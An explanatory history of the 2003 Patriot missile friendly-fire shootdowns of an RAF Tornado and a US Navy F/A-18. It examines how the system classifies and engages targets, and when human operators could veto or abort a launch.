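# The Patriot Friendly-Fire Shootdowns of 2003 and the Human Veto in Automated Air Defense

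## How an air defense battery decides to fire, and where a person can stop it

In the opening weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, U.S. Army Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, which the military calls fratricide. In the early hours of March 23, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait, after the system labeled the plane an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on a radar's signal. It killed the crew, whom MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) named as Kevin Main and David Williams. In early April, two Patriot missiles hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the incidents at the request of an Army general. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT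 on Patriot* (2007), he counted eleven engagements by U.S. Patriot units in that war, nine against Iraqi missiles and these two.

People were in a position to stop both shots. The human veto is a person's power to stop an engagement that a machine has proposed or begun, by refusing consent, halting it before launch or aborting the missile in flight. Its usefulness depends on when in the firing sequence the person can use it and on what the person can see.

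### What makes up a Patriot unit

The U.S. Army fielded Patriot in 1984 to defend against aircraft and later adapted it to shoot down missiles. Eighteen countries now operate it, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS. The basic fighting unit, the battery, has one radar, one control van, a power plant, radio masts and up to eight launchers. The radar is unmanned and steers its beam electronically from a flat antenna that does not rotate. Each launcher carries either four of the older PAC-2 missiles, which explode close to the target, or sixteen of the newer PAC-3, which fly straight into it, according to the Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*.

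The van, officially the engagement control station, is a metal shelter on the back of a truck. During an air battle, it is the only part of the battery with people in it. An officer, the tactical control officer, and an enlisted soldier, the tactical control assistant, sit at display consoles, and a third person runs the radios. In the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), one console operator starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure that the battery does not engage friendly aircraft. The second operator's job was therefore largely to veto engagements. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give identification and the decision to engage to the officer, and the firing itself to the assistant.

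Each battery belongs to a battalion, which had six batteries in the 1987 organization. The battalion's command post is a similar van, where a tactical director and an assistant watch a combined picture. The command post has no radar, so it merges the tracks that its batteries report. It also resolves conflicting identifications of aircraft and relays orders from the brigade and the Air Force. If a battery's data link is down, its crew has only their own radar picture and what they hear over the radio. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found that a Patriot battery in Iraq could be "very much alone", and that even the link to its battalion, its closest connection, was sometimes weak.

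### From radar return to launch

The 1987 manual explains the firing sequence in more detail than the Army's later public descriptions do. The Army has changed the software many times since, so some settings may have been different in 2003.

The radar searches its assigned sector, and when it gets a steady return, the computer opens a track, which is a running record of one object the radar appears to have found. Radio interference can produce a false track with no object behind it. The operators in the van see only a symbol on a screen. They can delete a track with a switch, but the radar will probably detect the object again if it is still in view.

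The next step is classification, the judgment of what kind of object the track is. The computer compares the track's altitude, speed and flight path with stored criteria and displays the result as an icon. The main classes of interest in 2003 were aircraft, anti-radiation missiles and tactical ballistic missiles. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) explains that a tactical ballistic missile burns its rocket only at the start of its flight and then follows an unpowered arc. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles and that it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but that it had no assigned role against aircraft. A friendly aircraft should therefore have been safe from every Patriot battery in the theater as long as its track was classified as an aircraft.

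Identification is a separate judgment of whether the track is friendly, hostile or unknown. In the automatic identification setting, which the Army preferred, the software scores each track. A track gains points for friendly behavior, such as flying in a safe-passage corridor, and loses them for hostile signs, such as entering a prohibited zone or jamming. The point values come in three fixed sets, for peacetime, rising tension and war. Every few seconds the software recalculates the score and assigns an identity, from "hostile" through "unknown" to several grades of "friend". An operator can overrule the result by selecting the track and pressing a switch, but pressing "unknown" only clears the previous identity and lets the software score the track again.

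A valid encrypted reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal overrides the score. IFF is a coded radio question that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically if it is working. It has five modes, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Mode 1 is an unencrypted code, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Mode 4 is encrypted, which makes it much harder to fake. After a valid Mode 4 reply, the system immediately labels the track a "true friend", an identity that no operator can assign by hand.

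A missing reply is much weaker evidence. The transponder may have failed, and the RAF's inquiry concluded that the Tornado's had a fault unknown to its crew. The battery may lack the current codes, as the one that fired on the Tornado did for Mode 1. The exchange itself may also fail. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq and that many training exercises had already shown the same weakness. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-46*, a manual for the much simpler shoulder-fired Stinger missile, reflects this uncertainty. It classes a target that gives no correct reply as "unknown", and the gunner hears a different tone from the one for a friend. Patriot's software, by contrast, counted a missing reply among the signs of a hostile missile. This has some logic, since an enemy missile will not send a valid reply, but it also counted against a friendly aircraft whose transponder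 had failed.

Identity then determines what the computer may do by itself. Commanders place each zone of airspace under one of three weapons control statuses:

| Status of the zone | Tracks the computer may engage in automatic mode |
|---|---|
| Weapons free | Hostile and unknown |
| Weapons tight | Hostile only |
| Weapons hold | None, though an operator may still engage a hostile track by hand |

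A "hold" zone over a refueling area or a return route is in effect a veto made in advance. It protects aircraft without anyone having to recognize them, but only if someone has drawn the zone. These are the 1987 rules for general air defense. The rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a unit may fire, can add further permissions. In 2003 they permitted self-defense against anti-radiation missiles.

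For tracks that remain eligible, the computer works out whether they threaten anything the battery is defending and how long the crew can wait. The manual gives the second quantity as a subtraction:

time left to launch = time until the target reaches the defended place − flight time of the Patriot missile

If a target is 50 seconds away and the interceptor needs 20 seconds to meet it, the crew has 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. When that time runs out, only an immediate launch can still meet the target. If the threat is real and the crew waits longer, the interceptor will arrive too late.

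The computer ranks the threats in a queue and re-sorts it every second. The operator can display the queue, but the order on the screen doesn't update until the operator presses the switch again. A blinking track number means the displayed order is out of date. A countdown beside each target shows, in automatic mode, the time until the system fires. A setting called operator override time keeps the target on the queue for a minimum period before firing, and a dash in front of the countdown means that only this review period is still delaying the shot. Commanders could set the period anywhere from 0 seconds, which adds no time for review, to 30 seconds.

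Before launch, the computer checks whether anyone has ordered a hold or a cease-fire on the target, or changed its identity to friend. Any of these stops the process. Otherwise, the computer sends a last IFF interrogation. A Mode 4 reply cancels the engagement, and a Mode 1 reply puts it on hold. If the IFF equipment is unavailable, the computer skips this step and continues with the launch.

After launch, the broken hexagon around the target symbol becomes solid, a missile symbol moves away from the battery, and the display counts down to intercept. For most of a PAC-2's flight, the radar guides it with commands from the computer in the van. A PAC-3 turns on its own seeker as it nears the target.

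### Withholding, halting, aborting

Patriot has two engagement modes, which differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, the system proposes an engagement but does not fire unless an operator approves it. The operator vetoes a launch by withholding approval, and one who is confused, distracted or unsure does this by default. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it before the countdown ends, so the veto requires action, and a confused operator who does nothing lets the missile launch. In either mode, the operator can still abort the missile in flight (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*).

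Writing on automated weapons commonly describes a person as "in the loop" when the firing sequence cannot finish without them, as in semi-automatic mode, and "on the loop" when it will finish unless they step in. Being on the loop is a form of supervisory control, which means watching over an automated process instead of performing the task by hand. In that role, the operator needs a reason not to shoot, rather than a reason to shoot, and has to find it in time.

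It is hard to establish how long a crew has to decide, even for one well-studied shot. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to engage, while Hawley put the time at less than ten seconds. Either way, the crew had little time to phone another headquarters.

An abort is the last chance for a person to stop an engagement. One method in the 1987 manual is to switch off the radar's transmissions, which destroys any of the battery's missiles in flight. It also erases every track the battery holds and ends its search, so a crew that uses it during a real attack can no longer see incoming threats. The crew must abort before the interceptor reaches its target, when they have usually just persuaded themselves that the target is an enemy.

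An operator's approval is only as reliable as the information behind it. If the operator's only source is the icon on the screen, keeping a person in the loop to approve each shot is little safer than keeping one on the loop to halt it. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew launched the missile at the Tornado after the system showed them an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

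### Where the automatic mode came from

Patriot's semi-automatic mode was a modest step up from Hawk, the Army's previous system, but its automatic mode was a much bigger change. When Hawley asked an engineer at the prime contractor where the automatic mode's control logic came from, the engineer said it came from Safeguard. Safeguard was the first operational American system against long-range ballistic missiles, and the United States deployed it briefly in the 1970s to protect against nuclear attack. Once a person authorized Safeguard to engage, its computer controlled the battle.

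That design was sensible for Safeguard, which would have fired at the edge of space in the first minutes of a nuclear war, when a mistaken shot would have done trivial harm compared with a missed warhead. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where the air is full of other traffic and tracks are often ambiguous. Hawley argues that the Army adopted the same logic without thinking hard enough about this change of setting. He calls such software "brittle", meaning that it applies fixed rules and copes badly with cases its designers did not foresee.

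Hawley also calls the automatic mode all-or-none, because operators have few ways to influence an engagement while it is under way. That description seems to fit the 1987 manual. The manual lists override times, hold zones and identity switches, but crews enter most of these values while setting up the battery, before there is any track to look at, and the point values in the identification score are fixed. Once a track is on the queue, the operator can stop the shot or let it happen, but cannot make the computer require stronger evidence for one descending object than for another.

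Hawley's history of automatic mode is harder to reconcile with the documents. He took part in development studies of Patriot from the late 1970s, which supported the view that the mode was unsuitable against conventional aircraft. He recalls that when Patriot was fielded, the Army's guidance was not to use it, and that it stayed in the system because the logic was available and a large war with the Soviet Union might call for it. Yet the U.S. Army's manual of February 1987, published four years before Patriot crews used the mode in combat, calls automatic the "preferred engagement mode", citing the expected intensity of future conflicts. The guidance may have changed within three years, or different parts of the Army may have disagreed, since Hawley remembers a faction that favored automatic operation from the start.

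Starting in 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scuds, which left crews too little time to work through each engagement by hand, so they switched to automatic mode. Hawley regards this as the start of "lethal autonomy" in practice, meaning the use of lethal force with little or no direct human oversight. There were anecdotal reports of near misses on friendly aircraft, caused by mistakes in classification and identification, but no shootdowns, and the Army came home proud of the system and inclined to trust it.

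That pride rested on doubtful figures. President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, the manufacturer, that Patriot had destroyed 41 of 42 Scuds, but a congressional investigation in 1992 concluded that it had downed no more than four of 47, as MIT Technology Review recounted. Even the higher figure would have been poor evidence that the automatic mode could leave aircraft alone, because it measured only success against missiles.

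Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning the air defense community about this reliance on automation, but by his own account it had no effect. Meanwhile, the air threat was changing in a way that favored automatic fire. By 1997 the U.S. Army was describing tactical ballistic missiles as perhaps the most alarming air threat outside Europe. The Defense Science Board found that when the batteries went to Iraq in 2003, their operating protocol was "largely automatic" and the Army had trained their operators to trust the software.

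## The Tornado shootdown: a wrong classification that the crew accepted

Three days after the invasion began, one of those batteries fired on Tornado ZG710, the second of a pair of RAF aircraft returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The missile hit at 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23. Some accounts say March 22 because it was still that date in Britain. The fullest public account comes from an RAF Board of Inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence summarized in May 2004. The Board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses, and it shared information with the U.S. Army's investigators.

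### The last minutes of the flight

Before engine start, the ground crew tested the Tornado's Mode 4 IFF and found it working. During checks on the way back into Kuwaiti airspace, the aircrew noted that the IFF switches were in the right positions. The pilot then began to descend. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) described a rapid descent from 23,000 feet. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, called it a combat landing, in which a pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives toward the runway.

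The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol for one appeared on the crew's screen, heading straight for them. The Tornado did not respond to an IFF query. The crew launched a missile, which hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet before either airman had begun to eject.

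Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, gives the crew's side in *Army of None* (2018). The decision fell to a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. Her unit was using older equipment than it had trained on, and the Army had attached it to a battalion it had never worked with. The crew had already shot down one ballistic missile. A little over an hour before the Tornado came in, a U.S. Army sergeant had thrown a grenade into a command tent at a nearby base, and nobody yet knew whether more attacks would follow.

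When the missile symbol appeared, the lieutenant tried to check the computer's classification by radioing other Patriot units to ask whether they also saw an anti-radiation missile. None did, but their radars may not have been in a position to detect one, so the check gave her very little information.

### What a veto could have made up for

The Board named eight contributory factors. Some dated from long before the war and others from that night, and the Patriot crew could have addressed only a few of them.

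Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types in use around the world. The Board called them "very broad" and thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq, which, according to The Times, fired no such weapons at coalition ground systems during the war. An operator can overrule a bad classification, but needs some reason to doubt it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, as *Army of None* recounts, but the Army had not included this in operator training. McCarthy points out that the crew could have typed in narrower criteria by hand if the battalion had sent them over the radio. They would have had to do this in the hours before the engagement, because it was too late once the symbol appeared on the screen.

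The unanswered IFF query must have looked like confirmation that the track was a missile, but it added almost no evidence, because the software had already counted the missing reply when it classified the track. The Board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented that classification. The query therefore could not clear the Tornado, only aircraft with working transponders, which were not the ones at risk.

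The Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any IFF query during the mission. It thought the most likely cause was a power supply failure, which did not always trigger a cockpit warning. It concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment off, though *Army of None* leaves that possibility open. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft had logged no fault. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but the aircrew could have followed them only if they knew their IFF had failed, and the Board found the instructions on the subject misleading. The Patriot crew could have made up for the fault only by not treating the lack of a reply as evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

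The battery also had no codes loaded for Mode 1, the unencrypted kind of IFF. The Board counted this as a factor because it removed a second way of recognizing a friendly aircraft. It may have made no difference to this aircraft, since a power failure that disabled Mode 4 could well have disabled Mode 1 too. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout, so *Army of None* overstates the problem when it says that the battery could not have seen a reply even from a working transponder, which was true only of Mode 1.

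The missing communications equipment probably did more to weaken the veto. It was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach the battalion and other units only by voice, through a relay at a neighboring battery. The Board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognize the track as a friendly aircraft with a failed IFF. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, the crew did not know that the Tornado was one of a pair, that the other aircraft's IFF was working, or that ZG710 was following the published airspace rules. Air traffic control had already cleared ZG710 to land, so someone on the coalition side knew what it was.

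With that information, a person could have made a better decision than the computer, which did not have it. McCarthy doubts that the relay could have delivered the information in time during what looked like an attack. The lieutenant did get answers from other units, but the question was about missiles. Asking whether a friendly aircraft was descending toward Ali Al Salem might have been more useful, although that is easy to see in hindsight, and the question would have had to reach someone with the wider picture.

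The rules of engagement let the crew fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defense. According to The Cove, the battery was also under a "weapons tight" order, but this did not protect the Tornado because a track labeled as an incoming anti-radiation missile counted as hostile. The Board concluded that the rules were not robust enough to stop a friendly aircraft from being misclassified and then engaged. Within weeks of the shootdown, Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, had made a similar argument in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. He said that if Patriot crews could not tell a missile from an airplane, they needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". The crew were free to decline a shot that the rules allowed, but the rules included no guidance on when to do so.

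The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had practiced recognizing generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's own weapons or to false alarms. The training discouraged the crew from vetoing an engagement, so the veto could hardly make up for the training's flaws.

Finally, ZG710 followed the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, and the Board thought it might have flown a different path if those procedures had accounted for the locations of the Patriot batteries and the range of their missiles. The crew in the van could not change the route, but planners could have moved it or declared a "hold" zone over it. A zone might have helped less than it seems, because the crew could still have fired by hand and would probably have kept their right of self-defense.

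### Whether waiting would have saved the aircraft

The Board also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. The Tornado matched the criteria because it was descending, and it could not go on descending like that for long, since an aircraft approaching a runway has to slow down, line up and level off. On this finding, waiting would probably have been enough to prevent the shootdown, even if the crew never worked out that the track was a friendly aircraft.

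The published summary does not give the length of the delay or the basis for "probably", but a report in The Times allows a rough estimate of how much longer the crew could have waited. It said the Tornado was about 16 miles from the battery when the missile hit, or "one minute's flying time". Those figures are inconsistent, because covering 16 miles in a minute requires a speed of 960 miles per hour, well above the speed of sound, and an aircraft returning to land would be much slower. At an assumed 500 miles per hour, the Tornado would have needed almost two minutes to reach the battery. If the distance is right, the crew could have held fire for another 30 seconds and still intercepted the target roughly 12 miles out.

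The crew's main evidence of a missile was one radar's classification. The lack of a reply to its identification query proved little, and nobody else saw the missile when the crew checked by radio. Firing early is reasonable when false alarms are rare, because waiting leaves less time for a second shot if the first misses, and here the battery's own radar and crew appeared to be the target.

Political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that even a more experienced crew could probably not have reduced the risk much, because Patriot's IFF problems left very little time or information for overriding the system. This is a strong objection to relying on operators to recognize a friendly aircraft from inside the van. It is a weaker objection to a short delay before firing, which needs no extra information, although the crew would have to know that such mistakes happen and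 that they are allowed to wait.

The crew could also have aborted the missile in flight. The Ministry of Defence summary mentions no attempt to do so, and nothing suggests that the crew learned anything between launch and impact that would have changed their minds.

### A minute, ten seconds or three minutes

Whether the crew could realistically have delayed firing depends on how long they had, and the sources disagree. The Board's figure of about one minute to decide has the best evidence behind it. The Board had witness statements from both countries, and McCarthy notes that the battery had a built-in data recorder. The Times, The Cove and *Machine Failing* repeat the Board's figure, so they don't independently confirm it. The summary doesn't define the interval, which could run from the symbol's appearance to the actual launch or to the last moment at which a launch would still have worked.

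In 2007, Hawley gave his figure of less than ten seconds, without citing a source, in a sentence about how little time Patriot crews have against ballistic missiles. The system had not identified the Tornado as a ballistic missile. His team had read documents from the boards of inquiry, some of them classified, so the figure may well measure a real interval, such as the time between the failed IFF query and the launch. But it is hard to reconcile with the lieutenant's radio call if it covers the whole decision, because asking other units what they could see and waiting for their replies would probably have taken most of ten seconds, if not more.

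The third figure comes from The Cove, which gives three minutes from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft, again without a source. That interval includes the missile's flight, so it does not necessarily conflict with a minute for the decision, but it fits poorly with the descent. The Board found that the Tornado met the missile criteria as it began to descend. If it started down from 23,000 feet, it had lost about 5,000 feet when the missile hit. Over three minutes, that is about 1,700 feet per minute, which is gentle even by airline standards. A minute for the decision and perhaps half a minute for the missile's flight would give about 3,400 feet per minute, closer to the rapid descent that the other accounts describe. This check is rough because it relies on a newspaper's figure for the starting height and assumes a steady descent. It also can't rule out Hawley's ten seconds,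 since a combat aircraft can descend much faster than either of these rates.

The Board's estimate of one minute is therefore the best available. The crew had to fit everything they did into that minute, including the radio call, so they could not spend all of it thinking.

### Whether the crew consented or failed to object

The public record does not firmly establish which engagement mode the battery was in. If it was in semi-automatic mode, the crew approved a shot they should have refused, whereas if it was in automatic mode, they failed to stop one that was already under way.

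Flight International (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode" because its communications equipment was missing. The phrase therefore refers to the battery's isolation from its headquarters, but it sounds like automatic fire, which causes some of the confusion.

The Board did not name the firing mode, but its wording suggests that the crew approved the launch. It wrote that the crew "launched the missile" and considered what would have happened if they had "delayed firing". *Army of None* describes the lieutenant weighing the evidence before the crew fired. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* also describes the crew as acting on the computer's recommendation.

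Other sources point toward automatic mode. A few months before the British summary came out, CBS News reported that Patriot was almost completely automatic and that an operator had only seconds to override it, although the example it gave was a ballistic missile. MIT Technology Review and Hawley's 2017 history also describe the American batteries of this period as highly automated.

Patriot crews can set the mode separately for each type of threat, as *Army of None* explains, which resolves much of this disagreement. A battery could fire automatically at ballistic missiles and still need approval to fire at anti-radiation missiles, so general statements about automation in 2003 are weak evidence about this shot. However, after the Tornado's loss, the Army ordered its batteries to use semi-automatic mode for anti-radiation missiles. This suggests that at least some of them had been using automatic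 mode until then, which counts against the view that the crew consented to this shot.

The crew probably consented to the launch. Accounts of what this crew did describe people firing the missile, while those that point to automatic mode mostly describe Patriot in general. If so, human approval was already required that night and did not save the aircraft, because the lieutenant could refuse but nothing on her screen gave her a reason to.

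### The American finding

U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, announced its own conclusion the day Britain published its summary. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. They found no negligence, and the Army neither charged nor disciplined anyone.

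The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but the two governments differed more on the cause. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the three main contributory factors were the transponder failure, Patriot's wide missile criteria and its weak rules of engagement. The British explanation is more complete. A working transponder would have saved the aircraft, but its failure explains only why the battery did not recognize the Tornado as friendly. The broad criteria led the battery to classify it as an incoming missile, and the self-defense rules then allowed the crew to fire.

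The word "perceived" also limits what the American finding can show, because the investigators judged the crew by what the crew believed at the time, which was what the computer had displayed. Clearing them of negligence meant that they had done what the Army required, and this did not include looking for a reason to hold fire.

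## The F/A-18 shootdown: how an order to get ready became an order to fire

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a Patriot battery fired on it, so they had the batteries drop their launchers to standby, according to Hawley's 2017 history. The computer stayed in automatic mode and could handle an engagement up to the launch, but no missile could leave until someone brought a launcher back to ready. If nobody acted, the battery would now hold fire, much as it would in semi-automatic mode.

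Using semi-automatic mode would have been simpler, and the Army did order it for anti-radiation missiles. Ballistic missiles leave less time, and Hawley thought engaging them was too fast and complicated for a person to take part directly. Standby seemed like a compromise in which people controlled when shooting could begin and the computer did the rest. On April 2, ten days after the Tornado shootdown, a battery operating this way shot down the F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

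### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

On March 24, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to a U.S. Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but caused no American casualties, AP reported at the time.

The Los Angeles Times wrote that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing. The battery may have been preparing to fire, but the lock is weak evidence of that. Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft "on a regular basis", according to an F-16 pilot quoted in the newsletter Trench Art, whose article on the clash draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war. Pilots dropped chaff, maneuvered hard and radioed the airborne control planes to get the battery to break its lock.

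The Air Force insisted that the pilot did not know the radar belonged to a Patriot. Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, guessed that the pilot mistook it for an Iraqi missile site and thought he had done the right thing. Other airmen were less apologetic, and one remarked that the Army now had one fewer radar to target them with. The remark shows how much pilots resented the batteries, but it isn't evidence of what this pilot believed.

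Like the crew that shot down the Tornado, he saw what looked like a weapon system aimed at him and fired in self-defense at his own side. The only anti-radiation missile reported to have hit a Patriot battery in this war came from an American jet.

Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter traveling with a Patriot unit, was close enough to the explosion to mistake it for Iraqi mortar fire, according to a Register article in the AI Incident Database. The battalion he had joined shot down White nine days later.

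### False missiles before the war

Most of what the public knows about that battalion's screens comes from Riggs, who was in its operations center in Kuwait in February 2003 when the symbol for an incoming ballistic missile appeared. A Raytheon employee threw open the door and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had just come close to shooting down a Navy F-18. He reported this in *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), once the military's rules for embedded journalists no longer prevented it.

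The radars sometimes showed friendly aircraft as missiles, but more often they showed missiles where there was nothing. This happened hundreds of times before and during the invasion, according to *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), and soldiers had only unreliable cell phones to ask other batteries whether a target was real. The battalion's commander demanded an explanation from a Raytheon representative. The company's trainer said he could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practice recognizing them. When another battery shot down the first real Iraqi missile on March 20, a soldier in the van told Riggs he had at first wondered whether it was real.

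A battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but the Army did not tell the units in Kuwait. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a paper from its air defense school, listed the failure to share such anomalies among the campaign's problems. White's father said coalition pilots heard nothing about the false tracks either.

Senior people knew something about the problem. White's family later sued Raytheon. In that case, Daniel Roy Kirby, a Raytheon executive who had been an officer at the Army's air defense center during the war, declared that the Army had known before April 2 of documented cases in which Patriot misidentified friendly vehicles as enemy targets. The Arizona Daily Star explained that Raytheon had an interest in showing this because it was arguing that courts should not second-guess the Army's decision to use the system anyway. But an Army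 spokesman did not deny Kirby's claim, and said he was referring to a problem already described in a public report.

### The launch

Shortly after midnight on April 2, White and a second F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala, flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that more than 1,000 aircraft flew over Iraq each day and that White, in his last email home, had named American Patriots among his main concerns. The Army was fighting its way toward Baghdad through the Karbala Gap, a chokepoint where intelligence officers had predicted missile attacks with chemical warheads.

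U.S. Central Command summarized its investigation in December 2004, twenty months after the shootdown. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command post, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The reports seemed to confirm one another, and the operators grew "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

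Riggs's Army sources described the same moments from inside Echo Battery, which was probably the second of these. The symbol on the crew's screens did not resemble any false track they had seen. It indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, and the display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's position. The missile also appeared on the command post's display, along with a second target that the system had labeled unknown.

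The crew had better reason to believe in this missile than the crew that shot down the Tornado had to believe in theirs, because other Patriot radars showed it too. But radars running similar software are not independent sources, since the same fault may affect more than one of them. Once the command post has accepted a track, a battery's crew may also treat their own data as confirming it when they would otherwise have doubted it.

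With the missile apparently seconds from impact, the tactical director at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director wanted only to prepare for an engagement. But the command post's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Once a launcher was ready, the system needed nothing further to fire, and the first available launcher fired.

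The Washington Post's version of the summary says instead that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, which would make the shot a deliberate decision. Hawley's version is more convincing because he had seen inquiry documents and Riggs had published much the same story thirteen years earlier. Riggs's own sources told him that the order to bring up the launchers had in effect "cocked the gun". Central Command or the newspaper may have described the order by its result.

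The crew could have called up a display of the track's flight data, which shows whether a target is moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. According to Riggs, the Patriot missiles launched before anyone could check it.

White saw two white flashes through his night-vision equipment, radioed that missiles had launched and tried to evade them. In a May 2003 news report reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan Dennis White* (2004), his father, who had spoken to Navy officials, said the missiles destroyed the plane in less than ten seconds. This third-hand figure is the only public indication of how long anyone had to abort, and nobody did. The screens in the van showed that the target was gone, and the crew celebrated until they learned what they had hit.

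### The crew that waited

Alpha Battery, part of the same battalion and about 100 miles to the south, nearly shot down the second F/A-18. At Alpha, the jet's symbol suddenly changed from an unknown target to a ballistic missile, and the crew received an order to launch. Alpha's officers held off while they examined the flight data, and the jet returned safely.

This is the clearest case in the 2003 record of the human veto working on Patriot. Alpha's crew made the check that Echo's crew had been too late to make, and there's no sign that Alpha had better equipment or training. Riggs's sources attribute the difference to time, since Alpha was farther from the front and its crew could take longer to look. They also had less reason to fear for their own lives.

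The following day, Echo's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post, which gave it authority to fire by itself, but its officers did not trust the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft, so this too was a successful veto. It was still worrying, because the crew had stopped believing the screen altogether and would probably have let a real missile through.

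Soon afterward the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, took away their authority to fire without its specific approval.

### A misclassified jet or a missile that was not there

Central Command found that the operators had mistaken White's jet for a missile, and the Defense Science Board wrote that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an attacking ballistic missile. Hawley's 2007 report for the Army gave the same explanation. On this account, the radar was tracking a real aircraft, but the system misclassified it.

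In 2017, Hawley gave a different account, writing that the supposed missile was a false track that the Army later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The seeker in the battery's PAC-3 interceptor looked for a ballistic missile, but there was none, and it found the F/A-18, which was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time". He did not explain why this account differs from his earlier report.

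The operators' chances of stopping the shot differ greatly between the two accounts. If the system had mislabeled a real aircraft, the track would have had an aircraft's speed, and a crew with a few more seconds might have noticed, as Alpha's did. If the track was false, its flight data would have described something the computer had constructed, which might well have moved like a missile. White's own symbol, if the radar had one, would have been elsewhere on the screen, and nobody would have had a reason to think that firing at the supposed missile endangered his plane.

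IFF would probably not have helped in either case, even if White's transponder was working perfectly. According to the May 2003 news report, Patriot does not check for an IFF signal from a target it has labeled a missile, because missiles carry no transponders.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and a longtime critic of Patriot, worked out how such a false track might arise. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. It multiplies the delay by the speed of light and halves the result, because the pulse travels out and back. Suppose that a second Patriot radar nearby, in the same operating mode, is tracking the same aircraft. Some of its pulse also reflects toward the first radar, which may take it for an echo of its own. In Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, a set of slides, the resulting error is:

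extra distance = (speed of light × time gap between the pulses + difference in path length) ÷ 2

In Postol's worked example, the second pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds late. Light travels about 30 kilometers in that time, so the first radar shows a second object, a ghost, about 15 kilometers beyond the aircraft. Because the radar points upward, the ghost also appears higher than the aircraft. Postol calculated that for certain aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile. In his example, an ordinary jet flying at 85 percent of the speed of sound produced a ghost that resembled one of the short-range missiles Iraq was firing.

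The coalition had about 60 Patriot units in the theater. John Pike, who ran the think tank GlobalSecurity, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many so close together. Postol had to estimate where the batteries were, and his title reflects the limits of his analysis. He shows that interference could have produced such tracks, but not that it produced this one.

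In Hawley's account, the jet happened to be near a missile that did not exist. Postol's explanation would make this less of a coincidence, because the jet itself would have produced the ghost missile. The ghost would have been on the same line of sight from the radar, so an interceptor sent toward it could easily have passed near the aircraft. The radar would then have detected White's plane after all, but shown it in the wrong place and moving in the wrong way. The official summaries would be loosely right that the operators mistook a jet for a missile, but would leave out what made the mistake so hard to catch.

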